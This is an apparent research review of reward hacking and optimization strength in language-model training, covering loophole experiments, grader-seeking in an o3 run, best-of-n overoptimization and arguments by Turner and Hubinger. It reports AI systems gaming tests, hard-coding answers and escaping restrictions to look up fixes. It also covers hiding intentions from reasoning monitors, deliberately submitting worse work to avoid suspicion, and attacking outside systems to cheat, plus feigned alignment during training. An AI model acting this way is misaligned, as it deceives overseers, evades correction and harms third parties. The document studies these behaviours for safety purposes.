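Researchers have to follow one model through training to find out whether reinforcement learning itself increases hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, did this in 325 runs, training Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems from the website LeetCode. They deliberately left loopholes in two environments. In one, the model could supply its own tests, and in the other, it could write code that worked only on the examples in the prompt. A successful hack earned the same reward as a correct solution.

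Hacks that were rare at the start of training could spread quickly until they made up at least half of all answers, a point Deng and colleagues call the onset. The initial hacking rate did not determine when the onset occurred. Some models with a higher initial rate took longer to reach it, and the timing also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe.

Sampling more answers per problem made the hacking start earlier. A hack that occurs in one answer in 1,000 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 answers, but in 6.2% of groups of 64. The model and the loophole stayed the same, so the earlier start is a direct effect of stronger optimization.

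Idealized training would preserve the ratio of honest solutions to hacks on each problem, since both earn the same reward. Real training can change this ratio because training on one problem affects how the model handles others. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, only hacks earn the full reward, and the habit of hacking can spread to problems it could have solved honestly. Deng and colleagues found such effects between problems. They also found that hacking took over earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other orderings, perhaps because correct answers to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with hacks.

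The hack that came to dominate was sometimes initially less common than others. In the environment with visible examples, the untrained model fairly often wrote ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass. It much more rarely used the familiar trick of hard-coding the expected outputs, but that hack eventually took over. Raising a behavior from one answer in 1,000 to half of all answers requires only about 2.8 nats if nothing else changes, so training can reach this kind of hack long before it approaches exact maximization.

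Larger coding agents have also developed new hacks as training continued. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one such agent, a model with 80 billion parameters. Its training tasks included repairing real software projects whose correct fixes were already public. The team removed the later project history that would have revealed those fixes, but during later stages of reinforcement learning the agent found many new ways to retrieve them over the internet. The agent got better at evading the restrictions during training, although looking up the answer is an obvious shortcut. The team does not give a hacking rate for each stage, so the size of the increase is unclear.

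*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the same flaw in a standard set of software tasks. While training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers tracked its attempts to look up future fixes.

Hacks can carry over to tasks outside training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested small models on LeetCode problems after RLVR on a different task. For the model that hacked most, 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. The rates were lower than on an easier programming benchmark, whereas Thaman's models cheated more on harder tasks. A likely reason is that harder LeetCode problems are also harder to cheat on successfully, while Thaman kept the same shortcuts in the harder tasks.

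### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately poor proxy reward. The proxy was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response, and did not depend on whether the answer was right. Over 476 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.02), the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero.

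The true reward hardly moved even though accuracy fell sharply, because missing answers replaced wrong answers as well as right ones. Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0. On 320 separate questions, the original model was right 50% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, for an average score of 0.10. The trained model was right 7% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and otherwise gave no usable answer, for an average of about 0.03.

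Length probably explains many of the missing answers. Responses grew from an average of 136 tokens early in training to the limit of 256, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the limit could cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk can't say whether the model also learned to avoid answering, and they did only one training run. Either way, the result resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because space was limited, the proxy left out the answer, and optimizing the other attributes crowded it out.

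The policy reached an extreme in length but remained far from the proxy's maximum. The proxy measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average, up to a cap of 3, so the highest possible reward was 6. The trained model's responses averaged only 0.6 citations and 1.1 legal terms, far fewer of both than an exact maximizer would have included.

Early in the run, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats. If that is an average per token, as in many training logs, it comes to between 1 and 2 nats per response. With a proxy this poor, even weak optimization reduced accuracy, and the KL penalty did not prevent the drop.

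### Siding with the grader

A model that works out what its grader rewards, and does that instead of what people want, is closer to the agent in the catastrophe arguments than a model that has learned a single hack, which may do little harm outside the task where it was learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency at four points in an OpenAI reinforcement learning run for o3. The run included no safety training.

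The researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish the task.

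The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A similar shift appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU laws. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others. When the documents said that those other authorities conflicted with one another, the model's choices changed much less during training.

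This is good evidence that a model can come to favor its grader's preferences during a production run, because the researchers compared checkpoints of one model on the same tests. They also considered whether later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the results. But a more direct measure changed less. On tests designed to reveal such behavior, two checkpoints from the run mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Following a grader's preferences is also a much weaker tendency than searching for the highest possible reward.

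Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety documents for its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the training reward, which suggests the model used it to score well. These findings concern awareness of a grader, which is not the same as cheating.

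In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in the kind of coding environments with tools that the company uses in production. According to Rogero, learning to cheat sharply increased deception, disruption of monitors and sabotage of safety research. RLHF removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting, which explicitly allows the cheating during training, worked better, although later work found gaps in its protection.

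The sabotage in Anthropic's study looks like a broader change in the model's behavior, which neither edge instantiation nor a familiar coding shortcut describes well. It suggests that a common, low-stakes hack can lead to more dangerous conduct even if training never reaches the exact maximum of a reward. The study does not show how much reinforcement learning is needed to produce such conduct.

By Rogero's account, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to exchange messages and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only after the system crashed in early July. It fixed the vulnerabilities and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned.

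Attacking other organizations for a better test score resembles edge instantiation more than copying an answer file does. But the models got there through a series of exploits, and nothing in the account suggests that they searched all possible plans for the best one. Rogero argues that training reinforced the earlier exploits as they happened. That is plausible, but the sequence of events alone can't show how much of the behavior came from the rewards and how much from abilities the models already had.

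### Patches and the hacks they miss

Developers can often reduce hacking by fixing the environment. Thaman hid the grading files, verified intermediate steps and applied stricter checks, which cut the average hacking rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. If cheating had accounted for much of the models' success, these changes should have lowered the completion rate more.

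The Qwen Team blocked commands that tried to reach a project's online copy and told the agent the action was prohibited. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team says it then checked manually and found the hacks "effectively eliminated". Xiaomi's researchers also updated their training environments and repeatedly confirmed that their model did not exploit the flaw.

The usual reply, that patching selects for hacks nobody notices, applies to penalties based on a monitor. In a 2025 OpenAI study that Rogero cites, models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions and kept hacking. The reply applies much less to removing an answer file, which takes away the reward for every hack that relies on that file. Qwen's rule falls between these cases, because it blocks a recognizable pattern of commands but could miss a new route to the same answer.

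Models have also tried to hide cheating when the test itself included no such penalty. In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, quoted by Højmark and colleagues, a model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A detector that looks only for unusually high scores would miss this.

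Thaman manually checked 50 runs that the automatic rules had not flagged and found no missed hacks. But if the rules missed hacks in 6% of unflagged runs, a sample of 50 would still contain none about 5% of the time. A 6% miss rate would be several times larger than the 0.8% hacking rate measured after the fixes. The check therefore gives some reassurance about the overall result, but it can't establish that the true rate is near zero.

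Wang and colleagues argue that patching loopholes separately is not enough, because stronger optimization moves from exploiting superficial features to exploiting the evaluator and then its environment. The Qwen agent and the OpenAI incident fit part of this account. They also show why a patch should be tested over continued training, since a model may later find a way around a patch that seems to work at one checkpoint.

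Developers can also delay hacking without identifying every loophole. Deng and colleagues used a few training runs to build a simulator that predicts when hacks will take over, then used it to choose four new orderings of the same problems. In real training, hacks took over 96.6% later, on average, with these orderings than with four standard ones. Before then, the new orderings also produced slightly more correct solutions. The delay gives developers more useful training before they need to stop, but the method can only predict hacks that their detector recognizes.

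## Optimization by the trained model when it is used

Training searches over policies and keeps changes that raise the reward. The trained model may also search over plans each time someone uses it. The catastrophe theorem of Marklund and colleagues concerns an agent that picks whatever leads to the highest expected proxy reward. Weak optimization during training therefore doesn't rule out a catastrophe if it produces a model that strongly optimizes its plans for a flawed goal.

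### Two optimizers

After deployment, a coding agent's weights usually stay fixed, but the agent can still compare several ways to fix a bug and choose the one it expects to work. The online essay *Two notions of a goal* contrasts this with people, who keep learning while they act.

A small amount of training can redirect a lot of planning. Suppose a base model can already plan by thinking of 1,000 options and picking the best by some standard, and 1% of the time its only standard is that the tests pass. Training it to always use that standard, with no other change, moves it at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the base model. Every plan is then the best of 1,000 by a flawed standard, which amounts to 5.9 nats of selection compared with picking an option at random. If a more capable model considered a million options, the selection would rise to 12.8 nats, although training would have moved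 the model no further. The KL limits on rare outcomes still apply, but they are relative to a base model that could already plan well.

### Turner's case that agents need not chase reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent trained on a reward won't necessarily try to maximize it, though many people assume it will. He describes reward as changing the network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. If a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can, training strengthens routines such as recognizing trash and picking it up, but doesn't automatically add a desire for reward. If the robot later learns that pressing a button delivers reward, it has little reason to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

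Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that earn high reward, and replies that it selects just as strongly for whatever accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. Evolution likewise selected people for genetic fitness without making them fitness maximizers. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward, but they require conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

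Turner also argues that an agent can plan well without searching for the plan that a grader would score highest. He imagines one child who wants his mother to rate him as hard-working and another who wants to work hard. The first child benefits from any flaw in his mother's judgment, and finds more flaws as he gets smarter. The second may compare a few plans using his own rough estimates, but has no reason to look for a plan that fools those estimates. Edge instantiation requires searching a vast set of plans for the highest score, which an agent like the second child doesn't do.

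These arguments show that an agent trained on a flawed reward need not maximize that reward, but they don't show that the agent's own goal is safe. A robot whose goal really is to put trash in cans might tip the cans over to fill them again. Considering only a few plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because the process that proposes the plans might favor bad ones, as in Yudkowsky's example of the cauldron.

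Turner limited his essay to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, and said he had not analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. This gap is important because a language model has learned about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about them during training and does well, training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point. It fits the o3 experiment, in which later checkpoints followed a grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern disagrees with Turner more broadly and argues that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

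### Hubinger's worry about long tasks

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but expects alignment to get harder. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) lists the probabilities he assigned to three risks in early 2024. He gave a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would be catastrophic, and has since lowered that to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reinforcement learning accidentally bringing out a misaligned character that the model had learned to imitate, and 20–25% to the risk from reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world.

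His argument about long tasks has four steps:

1. Developers have a strong economic reason to train models for jobs such as running a company, and these jobs reward gathering resources and power.
2. Doing such jobs well requires an agent that pursues goals coherently over a long time, so enough training on them will probably create one.
3. Most agents of this kind would pretend to be aligned during training, so that training leaves their goals intact.
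4. Once an agent is pretending, rewards based on outcomes no longer correct its goals, which can stay or become badly misaligned.

Hubinger thinks that smaller amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a character already present in the base model. In November 2025 he saw little of the kind of training his first two steps require, but he thought the field was clearly moving toward it. He pointed to Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business to make money. Training on such a task would directly select for acquiring resources and influence.

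Reinforcement learning compute has grown since, and some coding agents now train on attempts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. This growth is only partial evidence that training has reached the conditions Hubinger describes, because a long attempt may still give the model no use for power. A program repair task, for example, usually ends when the tests run, and controlling money or people rarely helps with it.

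A commenter on the post replied that reinforcement learning selects only weakly for ruthless planning. The commenter argued that a model would need "a LOT of selection" to abandon the mostly benign behavior it learned from human text and earlier alignment training. Developers also examine models' written reasoning and internal activations, so they can base corrections on more than outcomes. Hubinger agreed that current efforts are working, but said he worries mainly about future models sabotaging safety research.

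How much training selects may matter less than what it selects for, because even a very rare tendency can spread during a long training run if it earns more reward than the alternatives. A business simulation that counts only profit would favor ruthless planning whenever cheating raised profit, while one that reliably caught cheating might favor honest work. The commenter's argument therefore depends on which behavior long tasks reward, and Hubinger's post contains no measurements of that.

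Good behavior by current models doesn't show that smarter models will behave well. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike says that alignment is still "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people.

### Choosing among many answers

Developers can add optimization after training with best-of-n sampling. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the reward model often overrates the top-scoring answer.

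They prove that, under certain conditions, the average true reward changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows. A developer who finds the peak therefore doesn't need to look for a second one with more samples. In one test, they made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top 5% of 60,000 responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. The best of five samples falls in that region 23% of the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time.

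A softer rule than always taking the top-scoring answer is to pick at random among the samples, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. From about 50 samples on, this rule earned roughly 10% more true reward, but the developer needs some true scores to decide how soft to make it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a method that scores answers more pessimistically kept improving as the number of samples grew, while ordinary best-of-n overoptimized.

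Developers can also optimize the instructions a model receives. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the model was no more precise at identifying defects. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a worse case. A bad label caused correct warnings about missing tax clauses to be counted as errors, and an automated search for better prompts then removed the tax-compliance rules from the prompt. Neither change altered the model's weights, so a KL divergence measured during training would not include them.

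### Long reasoning and search loops

A reasoning model can do something similar to best-of-n within a single response by drafting an approach, checking it and trying another. If it considers 100 independent approaches and keeps the one it judges best, the distribution of its final choices is about 3.6 nats from the distribution of its first ideas. This doesn't increase the model's KL divergence from its trained policy, because the whole response is sampled from that policy. The model selects by its own standard, which may be correctness, the expected grade or something else.

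Models may also plan without writing the plan down. *ParaScopes* (2025) summarizes evidence of planning inside a language model writing poems and inside networks that play chess or block-moving games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the chess work to longer plans and alternative moves. These studies show that training can produce internal look-ahead, though the chess networks' plans are only about the board.

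Search loops use many attempts, and sometimes many agents, to raise one score. *PACEvolve++* (2026) describes an evolutionary version in which a model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores them, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Repeated selection of this kind is much stronger than a single choice among the same number of candidates. Choosing the best of 1,000 independent programs applies 5.9 nats of selection. If an agent instead makes 100 changes in each of ten rounds and always continues from the best one, the ten choices together apply about 36 nats, measured against continuing from a random change each time. Some systems also train the proposing model during the search, so training and use are not always clearly separate.

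More search does not reliably correct for a flawed score. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Under three search methods, Claude Code passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones.

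The typical gap between visible and hidden test scores persisted with more search steps, and the worst gaps often grew. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but part of it may reflect a lack of skill, since an agent can try to make features work together and fail. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation.

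The evaluators can also have loopholes. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which lets a coding agent direct its own search, reports that several evaluators from earlier work allowed reward hacking and had to be corrected.

### Adding selection at use to training

Suppose training moves a policy 10 nats from its reference policy, and a developer then returns the best of 1,000 samples. That final choice is 5.9 nats from the trained policy, so the obvious total is 15.9 nats. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns that KL divergences from different starting points do not simply add up. The exact total is

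5.9 + the average of ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ) over the selected responses

where π is the trained policy and π₀ the reference. Over ordinary responses from the trained policy, this average is 10. Selection can change it, because the selected responses may be ones that training made especially likely or unlikely.

Suppose, for example, that reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and that training reached the highest average reward possible within 10 nats. That average is √20, or 4.47, points above the reference average. Under the exponential formula for the best policy, the log-ratio also rises by 4.47 for each extra point of reward. If the developer selects the best of 1,000 samples by the training reward, that sample scores 3.24 points above the trained policy's average, which adds 4.47 × 3.24, or 14.5, nats to the log-ratio.

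| What the developer selects for | Total KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|
| Something unrelated to the training reward | 15.9 nats |
| The same reward as in training | 30.4 nats |
| The lowest training reward | 1.4 nats |

Adding the nats from training and selection is therefore right only in the first case. In the second, training and selection together raise the reward by 7.7 standard deviations, which would take at least 29.7 nats by any method. Many of the nats in real training come from changes that don't raise the reward, so selecting for the same reward would usually add less than 14.5 nats to the simple sum.

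Picking the highest-scoring of many responses when the model is used can also make a rare hack common. If the trained policy uses a hack once in 1,000 responses, and the grader scores it above everything else, the top-scoring response out of 1,000 will be that hack 63% of the time. A developer who tested single responses might never have seen it.

### Do current agents maximize?

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best one. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) gives the example of a person who stops looking for an apartment after finding an acceptable one. An agent that did the same would fit the catastrophe arguments less well than a maximizer, although Yudkowsky's cauldron example shows that a plan the agent finds acceptable can still be terrible.

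Some agents do stop early. In *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), AI agents played decision-makers working toward a solution with another agent. Even with access to a score for each solution, they often ended the conversation before reaching the best one, especially when the other agent struggled to make progress. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually, while most of the models either kept using one solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly.

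Other agents neither maximize nor satisfice. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that tool-using agents, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, rarely used their own judgments of the evidence to decide when to stop searching. Allowing one model to answer without evidence made it stop too soon. On questions where the source would start working after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result 55% of the time.

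The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on assigned tests, were much more persistent. But an agent can persist until it reaches a passing score and then stop, so even this case doesn't show that the models were seeking the highest possible score.

None of these studies distinguishes an agent that stops because its result is good enough from one that can't do better. A better experiment would give an agent a task with an easy passing mark, room for much higher scores, and ample time and tools. Researchers would first confirm that the agent could reach the higher scores when told to. They would then test whether it pursued them without that instruction and, if so, how much it harmed things the score didn't measure. Repeating this at several points in a long reinforcement learning run would show whether training makes agents more likely to maximize.

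Even if agents stopped searching once they found a good enough solution, developers could place them in a search loop that always keeps the highest-scoring candidate. The whole system would then keep optimizing the score long after the agent alone would have stopped.
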